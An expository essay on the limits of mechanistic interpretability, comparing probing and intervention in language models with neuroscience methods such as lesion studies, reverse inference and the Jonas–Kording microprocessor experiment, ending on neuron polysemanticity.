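# Limits of Inspecting a Machine's Internal States

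## What would it mean to find the cause of an output inside a machine?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a large set of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted, rather than on rules that a person wrote. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks. Anyone with a copy of such a model can read every number in it, record what happens while it runs, and change any of this. Mechanistic interpretability research uses this access to explain a network's behaviour in terms of the computations its parts carry out. Even so, researchers often cannot say why a network produced a given output. The difficulty is partly technical and partly that people use the words "cause" and "explain" for findings of very different strength.

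### From a text to the next word

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model studied in *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), each list holds 2,560 numbers and goes through 34 layers, each of which adds something to those numbers. Engineers call these running lists the residual stream.

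A layer contains two kinds of machinery. Its attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. At the position of "is", for instance, a head can draw on the list for "France" and add some of what is there to the list for "is". The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, treats each position separately. It multiplies the list by a table of numbers, puts every result through a simple rule (such as "replace anything negative by zero"), and multiplies again to get back to a list of the original length. Each of the results in the middle belongs to one neuron. Writing *h* for the lists that enter a layer, and leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

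*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

and *h*″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer the model compares the list at the final position with a stored pattern for each word in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the word.

The numbers in the tables are the weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. An activation is the value a part of the network takes while processing a particular input, so a question about France produces different activations from a question about Italy. Researchers use "component" for any part they single out, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

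Training runs the network on a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made that word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody writes a rule about capital cities. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. When ordinary software prints "Paris", a programmer can open the source code and find the line responsible. A language model's source code describes only the multiplying and adding, and the same code could print "Rome" with different weights.

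Researchers have no design document for the model to consult, but they can record its internal states completely. For Gemma-3-4B-it, the residual stream alone comes to about 87,000 numbers per token. A researcher can save them all, run the same text again and get the same numbers (apart from some rounding), or overwrite one and see how the rest of the computation changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that biological systems do not allow this level of access and control.

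The record of a model's computation does not by itself explain the output. With the weights and enough patience, a person could recompute "Paris" by hand, and could work out the model's answer about Japan the same way. But they would have no reason to expect either result before finishing the arithmetic. They would not know which of the numbers mattered, what those numbers stood for, or whether the model treats Japan the way it treats France. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Running the machine again also predicts its behaviour, but requires no knowledge of its mechanisms.

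### Three claims about "Paris"

Suppose that a model answers "Paris" and a researcher points to some component as the place where the answer comes from. The researcher could mean any of these:

1. The component carries information about the answer.
2. Changing the component changes the answer.
3. A stated algorithm, located in named components, explains the answer.

The claim that the component carries information about the capital is the easiest to support. The component's activations must predict the model's answer better than chance across many questions about many countries, including questions held back for the test. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations.

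A classifier's ability to read the capital from a model's activations is weak evidence about how the model works. Each country has one capital, so a classifier that has learned the pairs can infer the capital from any activation that identifies the country. It could get "Paris" from the word "France" before the model has computed anything.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same point about refusal, a chatbot's habit of declining harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something in an earlier layer could be affecting both the activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues complain that the literature often describes evidence of association in causal language.

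Such cases occur in real models. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B-it two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used a lens, a readout that turns an internal list of numbers into the words it most resembles. "Texas" was readable at the token "Dallas" and again at the last token, where the model was about to answer "Austin". Replacing the state or country at the city's token with another could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The same information was equally readable at the last token, but the model did not use it there.

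### Cause as the difference a change would make

The editing experiment relies on an idea of cause that many scientists use without naming it. The idea is called interventionism, and the philosopher James Woodward worked it out in detail. On this view, X causes Y if some change to X, with other things suitably held fixed, would change Y. A barometer's needle falls before storms because air pressure affects both, so the needle carries information about the weather. But the needle doesn't cause storms under this definition, because pushing it down brings no rain.

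Not every change to X will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives Woodward's four conditions for a proper intervention:

- The intervention alone sets X, and cuts X off from its usual causes.
- It does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. Handing out a pill fails this test if patients recover because they expect the pill to work.
- Nothing that influences Y by another route lies behind the intervention. An experimenter who checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match will find that needle and storm still go together.
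- Other causes of Y keep their values, except those on the path that runs through X.

The last condition depends on a choice about what to hold fixed. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score for "Paris" and also makes a later component subtract 3. Overwriting the first component so that it does neither leaves the score unchanged. Doing the same while holding the later component at its original value lowers the score by 3. Woodward's account allows both results, because the component has a direct effect on the score but no total effect. The claim that a component "does nothing" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what else was free to change.

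A network is close to ideal for such tests, because a few lines of code can overwrite one activation, leave its neighbours alone, and let the later layers recompute. Researchers either remove a component's contribution (ablation) or copy in an activation from a run on another text (activation patching). The condition about bypassing X is usually the difficult one, because researchers want to make claims about "the country" but they overwrite a list of 2,560 numbers.

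Zahedi and colleagues gave a model five worked examples followed by the name of a country, such as France, and the model replied with its capital. When they replaced the model's whole list of numbers at "France" with the list from a prompt about Japan, the model gave the new country's capital in 99% of cases. But the copied list holds everything the model has worked out at that token, not only the country's identity. So they tried a smaller edit, removing the part of the list that lay along a direction associated with "France" and adding twice that amount along the direction for "Japan". This moved the list by only 1–5% of its length as a vector, and it still produced the new capital for 73% of pairs. A random edit of the same size succeeded for none, which rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would work.

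The smaller edit works less often, but it is better evidence that the country itself makes the difference. It also works only up to a certain layer. Copying a list from a Japan prompt over the one at "Russia" changed "Moscow" to "Tokyo" at any layer up to 21, but changed nothing from layer 22 on, because the needed information had already passed to the later tokens.

### Paris and not what?

The question "Why did the model say Paris?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify an alternative output. The model said "Paris" rather than "Rome" because the text mentions France, and rather than "Lyon" because the text calls for the capital. Its choice of "Paris" over "of" has to do with the word "is" and English grammar. These are different causes, and different components very likely handle them.

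Interventionists measure an effect as the value Y takes when X is set one way minus the value it takes when X is set another way, so somebody has to choose the two settings. Some philosophers build this choice into causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes Jonathan Schaffer's proposal that causal statements have four places: *c* rather than *c\** causes *e* rather than *e\**. The standard view among philosophers recognises only two, the cause and the effect. The four-place form is safer for work on networks, whichever view is right. If a researcher swaps France for Italy in a prompt that asks for a capital, the components that settle the grammar do the same thing in both runs and show no effect, but they are still among the causes of the model naming a city at all.

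Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed that the input words that best explain an output depend on the alternative it is compared with. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued the text "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods for scoring each input word's influence usually picked "from", which explains little more than why the next word ends in "-ing". Yin and Neubig instead measured how much each word raised "barking" relative to a named alternative. The word that mattered was "dog" when the alternative was "crying" and "stop" when it was "walking". On sentence pairs where grammar determines which word should matter, the contrastive scores matched that word better overall than the standard scores, which did not always beat random numbers.

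### An algorithm with an address

The third claim is about what a component does, beyond the fact that it makes a difference. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) is a good example. They studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, on 225 prompts made from 15 sentence patterns and 15 countries. In their account, two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, move the country's name to the last position. A late MLP then adds output that shifts the residual stream from the country towards its capital, much as if it applied a function get_capital to "France".

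Several findings support the account. Both heads attend mostly to the country's name, and the more strongly they attend to it, the more of the name they write into the last position (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). Patching their outputs hurt the correct answer more than patching any other head's. But the layer 9 head's weights already map countries to capitals, so it does part of the job that the program assigns to the MLP.

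To show that a network runs a particular algorithm, researchers must show more than that its components matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a causal explanation in Woodward's sense answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The fetch-and-apply account makes such predictions at each step. If researchers change what the heads fetch, the capital should change to match. If they change what the MLP does, the country should still arrive at the last position but be processed incorrectly there. Researchers call it causal abstraction when all such predictions come true, meaning that the simple algorithm and the network respond alike when someone changes matching variables in both. They also need to state the range of inputs over which the match holds, since a match on 15 countries may not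 extend to all countries.

Even then, a different algorithm or a second route to the answer may fit the same results. For example, according to Barez and colleagues, the statement that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris may be true but incomplete. It can describe a real causal path and leave out others that lead to the same word.

### Marr's levels on a pocket calculator

The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis help show what a claim about an algorithm adds. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) states them as questions: what function the system performs (the computational level), what series of computations achieves it (the algorithmic level), and what carries those computations out (the implementation level). Weights and activations belong to the implementation level, which *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says includes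 "a physical or software medium".

At the computational level, a pocket calculator working out 6 × 7 is multiplying. An engineer with the full wiring diagram and the voltage at every transistor on every clock tick could derive each voltage from the earlier ones, up to those that light the display segments as 42. She might still not know how the calculator multiplies. It could add 7 six times, double 7 repeatedly to get 14 and 28 and then add those, or look up the answer in a stored table.

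Her record contains all the facts she needs to settle the matter, but they aren't labeled. For example, repeated addition would pass through a running total of 21. To look for it, she has to know how this calculator writes numbers, since 21 is 10101 in plain binary but 0010 0001 in a common scheme that codes each decimal digit separately. She needs a hypothesis to test. If the machine adds repeatedly, 9 × 7 should take nine additions where 6 × 7 took six, whereas doubling adds only two numbers in either case (7 and 56 for 9 × 7). She can also raise the running total by 1 halfway through the calculation and see whether the display shows 43, though a calculator that uses a table would have no running total to raise.

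Something similar has happened with a real network. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. Its makers knew the task exactly and had every weight, but researchers understood only in retrospect how the network did it. It used a method built on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would.

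## What did brain science learn when it faced the same problem?

Neuroscientists were trying to explain behaviour through the parts that produce it long before language models existed, and they use much the same methods as researchers who inspect those models. They record nerve cells while an animal does something, silence or destroy part of a brain to see what goes wrong, and trace which cells connect to which. For a long time they could record only a few cells at once, so they could blame disappointing results on poor data. Some scientists doubted that better data would be enough, and they tried biology's methods on machines that engineers already understood.

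### A broken radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, and he suspected that the more facts it gathered, the less anyone understood. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he looked for the fault in the research method. He imagined how biologists would repair a broken transistor radio if they knew only that it was a box that should play music.

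They would buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the hundred or so parts by shape and colour. Then they would take parts out one at a time and listen. Somebody would find that the music stops without a long extendable metal object, and would name it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory would find radios that play perfectly well without it but need an object made of graphite, the Really Important Component. The two camps would quarrel until a third researcher found the switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (They are presumably two aerials for different wavebands.)

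The biologists in this story end up with a correct list of all the parts, all the connections, and the effect of removing each part. They can use it to replace a part that is visibly burnt. But if several adjustable parts have drifted out of tune, the list doesn't help, because a badly tuned part looks the same and has the same connections as a well-tuned one. A trained repairman could fix the radio. Lazebnik thought the difference lay in language. Engineers draw circuits in a standard, quantitative notation, so they can recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen before. He wanted biologists to adopt a similar notation.

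The story is satire, so it is not evidence that real biologists would do so badly. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording later ran a version of it as an experiment.

### A chip with three behaviours

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early Apple computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. The team's simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording therefore had the kind of access to the chip that researchers have to a language model. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, much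 as a neuroscientist studies the behaviours of an animal. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded the first ten seconds of each.

Jonas and Kording also already knew how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off, and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The unit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each containing a few transistors. Most computer science students learn this as undergraduates. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead anyone towards this explanation.

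They began with the wiring diagram. They had written an algorithm that sorts nerve cells into types by their connections, and they used it to group the transistors around three registers. Some of the groups made sense. One contained the transistors that keep a stored value from one clock tick to the next, and two others contained mostly transistors that flip a signal to its opposite. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nobody could work out from these groups how it fetches or carries out an instruction. The diagram was still valuable, because the simulator could not have existed without it.

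Next they broke each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Breaking any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and breaking any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

Some of those 186 transistors stop only Donkey Kong when broken, but no transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. They belong to adders and other general-purpose circuits. Researchers who study brain damage take it as good evidence of specialisation when a lesion in one place impairs function A but not B, and a lesion elsewhere impairs B but not A. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion research, calls this pattern a double dissociation. A transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders fit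 it exactly. According to *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), the pattern arises in the chip because one program happens to use an operation that another does not. The claim that breaking a particular transistor stops Donkey Kong and no other game in the test is true in the interventionist sense, but it is a very bad guide to what the transistor does.

Neuroscientists also look for cells whose activity follows something in the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared the rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn in Space Invaders. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular brightness levels. Jonas and Kording knew what the five clearest examples did, and none had any direct connection with brightness. The pattern probably arose because the transistors switched on more often at some stages of the game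 than at others, and the picture also differed between stages.

Other analyses gave results that resembled brain data. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had little or no correlation, yet the group as a whole was far from independent, as researchers have also found with nerve cells. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over regions of the chip, much as an electrode picks up the summed activity of nearby tissue, each region had its own rhythms. Slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones, in roughly the proportions that brain recordings show. Many neuroscientists read that pattern as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself close to a tipping point, but in the chip the rhythms are by-products of the computation and carry almost no information about it.

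They then used the regional signals to look for influences between regions, with a method called Granger causality. It compares two ways of predicting a signal *Y*:

1. from the past of *Y* alone
2. from the past of *Y* and the past of another signal *X*

If adding *X* improves the prediction of *Y*, *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. *X* can pass this test without actually causing *Y*, just as a barometer's needle helps predict storms without causing them. On the chip, the method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which are flags that record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where results build up. But for Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone who didn't already know how the chip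 works would have had no way to tell the correct findings from the false ones.

Finally, Jonas and Kording approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors together as a mixture of six patterns over time. They compared each pattern with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but Jonas and Kording could name the patterns only because they had the list of 25, and they chose six patterns by hand because six gave the most interpretable results. Knowing that a chip has a clock and that it reads and writes memory also does little to explain how it computes.

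The study acknowledges that it doesn't show the chip is beyond understanding. It suggests that the analysis would have gone better with experiments that isolate one computation, methods that search for hierarchy, and, above all, better theories. For example, someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience loved it and others accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains respond differently to the same situation at different times and have spare circuits that take over when others fail. A chip runs any program its owner loads, but in a brain "the software is the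 hardware", and the hardware changes whenever the animal learns.

Jonas and Kording anticipated this objection and argued that most of these differences ought to make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of component instead of hundreds and nothing in it is random. Lazebnik had defended his radio example in the same way, arguing that if a method does poorly on a simple system, there is little reason to expect more from it on a complicated one. This argument seems right about size and randomness but is much less convincing about software. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which are stored in a separate memory chip, so the rules of Donkey Kong aren't in the 6502's transistors. A language model has no such separate store, and whatever it has learned about capital cities is in its weights. The absence of Donkey Kong transistors is therefore no reason to think that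 networks lack components for particular tasks. But the chip study still gives reason for caution with networks, because it showed that a standard lesion study can seem to find such components when there are none.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, develops this objection. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so a games programmer never has to think about transistors. Learning instead adjusts the whole brain or network bit by bit towards better performance, and the essay offers the guess that this ties the parts more closely to things in the world. That would explain why neuroscientists have found cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston, and why researchers find units with recognisable meanings in language models, when the same approach found nothing similar in a chip. The idea is plausible, though the essay asks whether anyone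 has argued it more rigorously. If it is right, there is more reason to trust findings that a component carries some information or that changing it steers the output. Its author still doubts that anyone has a thorough mechanistic account of either brains or language models.

Other critics objected to the choice of behaviour, because starting up a video game uses a large part of the chip at once and a careful experimenter would choose a task that isolates one function. Jonas and Kording agreed, and wrote that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. But they doubted that neuroscientists can do much better, since even a simple laboratory task usually involves perception, attention and other processes. In a public question session, *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), someone suggested that a lesion in a monkey may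 disrupt reaching but leave grasping intact, which looks like real knowledge about a pathway. Jonas answered that the biggest problem with lesions in complex animals is how well their brains recover and reorganise, which a chip cannot do. In this respect, lesions are easier to interpret in a chip than in a brain.

Some critics also charged that Jonas and Kording had done the analyses badly. Jonas said in the same session that one response had been that the paper only showed him to be a bad experimentalist. Others accepted his criticism of every method except the one they used themselves. The paper does describe its use of the methods as naive, and it acknowledges that newer ones might give some additional insight. Tyler Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, identified a real omission in the experiments, which broke transistors but never controlled them. An experimenter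 who set the voltages on one transistor and watched its output would soon see that it is a switch. Doing the same with small groups of transistors would reveal the logic gates, and then circuits such as adders. This would very likely work on the chip, because it has modules whose edges the experimenter could eventually find. Benster concedes that nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether a hierarchy of modules describes it at all.

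Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed trained networks as a better test of neuroscience's tools than a chip. Their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as nerve cells do, and they are shaped by training rather than by an engineer. Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how such a network works, because researchers who know the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing. She would judge an explanation by whether it correctly predicts the results of new experiments.

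That leaves open what an explanation should look like. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that it must be a faithful summary, both accurate and concise. The full wiring diagram of the 6502 chip doesn't qualify because it summarises nothing, and neither does the label "Donkey Kong transistor", which is concise but inaccurate.

### Lesions in a network that plays the game

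The microprocessor study led Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, to try lesions on an artificial network that played Space Invaders. Unlike the chip, this network contained what it had learned about the game. The tiny network took in twelve numbers that summarised the screen and chose among six actions. An evolutionary algorithm had selected its connections. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player.

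Fakhar and Hilgetag first silenced the neurons one at a time. Two input neurons mattered a great deal, but most others, including one they labelled neuron 0, hardly mattered. They then cut the connections one at a time, and the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself. This is odd, because silencing neuron 0 removes that connection and ten others, yet does almost no harm. The connection probably limits the neuron's activity. Neuron 0 sends out a bad signal without it, but sends nothing when silenced.

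So they tried many combinations of lesions and gave each part a Shapley value, a measure that game theorists use to divide a joint payoff fairly. It is, in effect, the average change in the score when a part is added to the network, taken over many random orders of adding the parts. Suppose that either of two parts is enough to score 100 points. Removing one leaves the score at 100, so single lesions give both parts a contribution of zero. When the parts are added in random order, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each averages 50. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a handful of pairs in which a second lesion restored the performance that the first had impaired. Brain researchers had already seen this in real nervous systems and call it the Sprague effect.

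The method requires a lot of computation. With *N* parts there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations of lesions, which for the 6502's transistors is a number with more than a thousand digits, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings even for their small network. A ranking of parts by importance also falls far short of describing an algorithm. On the 6502, the clock would presumably rank near the top, but readers would learn little from the ranking about how the chip adds.

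### From brain activity back to mental processes

Much research on human brains involves no intervention. Functional MRI scanners detect changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many nerve cells. Researchers give people a task, such as one that frightens them, and see which regions become more active. Many then reason in the opposite direction, concluding that a person is afraid because a region that was active when people felt fear is active in that person.

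Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined this habit, which goes by the name of reverse inference. Even if the activity is real (and a scan of a dead salmon once appeared to show some), the conclusion does not follow, because the region may be active for other reasons. The activity can still make fear more likely, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

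P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose that a brain region is active in 80% of scans in which people feel fear and in 10% of other scans, and that half of all scans involve fear. Out of 100 scans, 50 involve fear, and 40 of those show activity. Of the 50 without fear, 5 show it. An active region then means fear in 40 cases out of 45, or 89%. If the region were instead active in 60% of the scans without fear, it would mean fear in 40 cases out of 70, or 57%. The researcher would learn very little from the scan, even though the region responds to fear as reliably as before. The result also depends on how likely fear was before the scan, which *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* points out varies with the task people are doing. If only a fifth of the scans involve fear, the 57% drops to 25%.

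Poldrack estimated the real frequencies from BrainMap, a database of imaging results. Poldrack (2008) later wrote that reverse inference provides some information, but that this information is relatively weak because many different mental tasks often activate the same region. He recommended it mainly as a source of ideas for further experiments. The practice has continued to cause problems. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) criticises a well-known theory that emotion and deliberate reasoning compete in moral judgement, because the theory relies on activity in regions that are also involved in many other processes.

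Sometimes a brain region is too large for its activity to show which process is under way. Researchers have argued since 1861 about whether Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is specialised for language. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, analysed each person's brain separately and found that some subregions respond quite specifically to language, while others right next to them respond to many kinds of task. Activity in Broca's area as a whole is therefore poor evidence that someone is processing language, but activity in one of the language subregions is much better evidence.

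### One rhythm from many circuits

Some limits remain even when measurements are precise. Lobsters and crabs have a small group of nerve cells that produces a steady rhythm for the stomach muscles. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a three-cell computer model of this circuit and simulated more than 20 million versions, varying the properties of the cells and the strengths of their connections. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a rhythm like the one in real animals. Some of these had very different cell properties and connection strengths, although their output was almost the same.

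Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that different structures do the same job. Because of it, nobody can infer the circuit from the rhythm it produces. It also makes averages misleading. Suppose a rhythm requires two connection strengths that multiply to 16. One animal has strengths of 2 and 8, another has 8 and 2, and both are healthy. Averaging the two animals gives 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so the average describes a circuit that doesn't work and that neither animal has.

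A researcher with complete access to one animal could measure the connection strengths in its circuit. Those measurements would not show whether another animal's circuit is similar, or which of the measured values the rhythm depends on.

### When silencing one region disturbs another

Switching off a brain region can make a skill disappear even if the skill doesn't require that region. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) showed this in zebra finches, small birds that learn a song. When the researchers suddenly silenced a region that feeds into the birds' song circuit, the song was severely disrupted. But when they permanently destroyed the same region, the birds soon sang normally again. The birds could therefore sing without the region, although the silencing experiment alone would suggest that they needed it.

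Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, attribute the difference to the circuits downstream, which were used to steady input. Sudden silencing removed that input and disrupted them, whereas after a permanent lesion they had time to recover and could do their own work again. Otchy and colleagues had evidence of this recovery. Activity in the next region became abnormal right after the damage and recovered over the same few days as the song. This supports recovery over the explanation usually raised as an objection to permanent lesions, that the brain had found a replacement for the lost region.

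Benster describes a similarly surprising experiment in which Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly all the nerve cells of young zebrafish and then destroyed small groups of them with a laser. The effects on swimming varied widely. After losing one area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often.

A better choice of interventions can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that had to briefly remember which movement to make. While the mice waited, the activity of nerve cells in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. One side might sustain this activity by itself, the two sides might each hold a copy, or each might need the other. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and its activity returned to normal soon afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end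 of the wait. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it on the other side. Neither experiment alone would have shown this, and the researchers needed the competing hypotheses to know which two experiments to run.

### A complete diagram of a worm

Biologists have had an almost complete wiring diagram for one animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, for decades. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 nerve cells in its usual form. White and colleagues published the diagram in 1986, after tracing the cells through thousands of electron microscope images.

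The diagram has been very useful for explaining simple reflexes. When something touches the worm's head, it backs away, and researchers worked out how by following the connections from the touch-sensing cells towards the muscles and killing cells along the way with a laser. Jonas and Kording mention that losing a single connecting cell can change the worm's behaviour markedly. But biologists have not been able to calculate from the diagram what the worm will do next. It shows where cells meet, but often not whether a connection excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how strongly. It also leaves out chemical signals that drift between cells without using the connections. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated individual cells with light and recorded the responses of others. The signals did not spread as the anatomy had led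 them to predict, partly because of these chemical signals.

The 6502 is a useful comparison because Jonas and Kording considered it closer to *C. elegans* than to a mouse in scale and specialisation. Its wiring diagram was enough for a perfect simulation, since every transistor follows the same known rule. Biologists have the worm's wiring but know only part of the rules. Someone who downloads a language model gets both, as the weights include the sign and strength of every connection and the code specifies what each unit does with its inputs. This removes many of the difficulties of studying the worm, but as with the chip, a perfect simulation does not by itself explain how the system works.

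### What full access changes

Scientists have far less access to the inside of a brain than to the inside of an artificial network. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) recounts that Stevenson and Kording surveyed decades of recordings and found that the number of nerve cells scientists can record at once doubles about every seven years. At that rate, a laboratory that records 10,000 cells today would need around 160 years to reach the 86 billion in a human brain. Experimenters also want to control the cells, not just record them. Lindsay notes that access to artificial networks far exceeds what is possible even in the worm *C. elegans*.

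Several of the difficulties in this history come from poor access to the brain, and researchers who study an artificial network avoid them. They do not have to rely on samples or on averages over blocks of tissue. They can repeat an experiment without worrying that the network learned from the first attempt, as an animal might. They can also undo a lesion, and the network will not heal in the meantime. Lindsay writes that neuroscientists often explain a puzzling result by pointing to a chemical signal or a brain region that they did not record. Researchers who study a network cannot do this, because it has no unrecorded regions.

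Reverse inference is still a problem when studying models, but it is easier to deal with than in brains. A researcher who sees a component become active and concludes that a model is "thinking about France" is reasoning just as the brain imagers did. But the researcher can also run the model on millions of texts and count how often the component is active when the text has nothing to do with France. Researchers can therefore measure the probabilities in Bayes' theorem far better than Poldrack could from a database of other people's experiments, although they still have to decide which texts count as being about France.

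The zebra finch problem also takes a different form in language models. Hu and colleagues report that after researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. Unlike the bird researchers, those studying language models can hold the later components at their original values and measure the ablation's direct effect separately from its total effect. Researchers can also read a network's exact weights, but because of degeneracy, another network trained on the same task may solve it differently.

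Jonas and Kording had perfect access to the chip, so perfect access cannot prevent the failures they reported. They found transistors whose activity tracked brightness but that had nothing directly to do with it, and transistors whose loss stopped one game although no transistor was made for that game. More recordings from the same chip running the same games would have confirmed both findings. Hu and colleagues warn researchers who study networks against reading too much into either kind of finding. They also say researchers should treat their choice of what to study, whether single neurons, larger circuits or patterns across many units, as a hypothesis. An engineer can check such a choice for the 6502 against the designers' own division into registers, decoder and adders, but nobody designed a division like that for a brain or a trained network.

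## Into which parts should a network be divided?

Every explanation of a network describes it in terms of parts, and the choice of parts can make the explanation short or impossibly long. The engineer with the pocket calculator could describe repeated addition in one sentence by referring to a running total, but not by referring to separate transistors. A language model's designers divide its arithmetic into layers, attention heads and neurons before training begins, and training is not guaranteed to put one concept in each.

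There is a mathematical reason to distrust the obvious division of the residual stream into individual numbers. Later layers read this list of numbers only by multiplying its entries by weights and adding up the results. If the list is (3, 4) and the weights are (2, 1), the result is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both by 90 degrees makes the list (−4, 3) and the weights (−1, 2), and the result is still 10. Someone could rotate every list in the model this way, adjust the weights that read and write the lists to match, and get the same outputs. Every number in the residual stream would be different, so there is no special reason to expect the 47th number, for example, to mean anything.

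Neurons are a more natural way to divide a network. An MLP applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, to each neuron separately, so rotating the vector of neuron values generally changes the outputs. This gave researchers some reason to hope that each neuron would represent one thing.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running the network on many inputs and seeing which ones activate it most. They did this with InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Some neurons in such models respond to simple things like curves, but *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one deep in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made it famous in 2020 as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds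 to several things with no apparent connection.

Researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of the neurons (1.7%).

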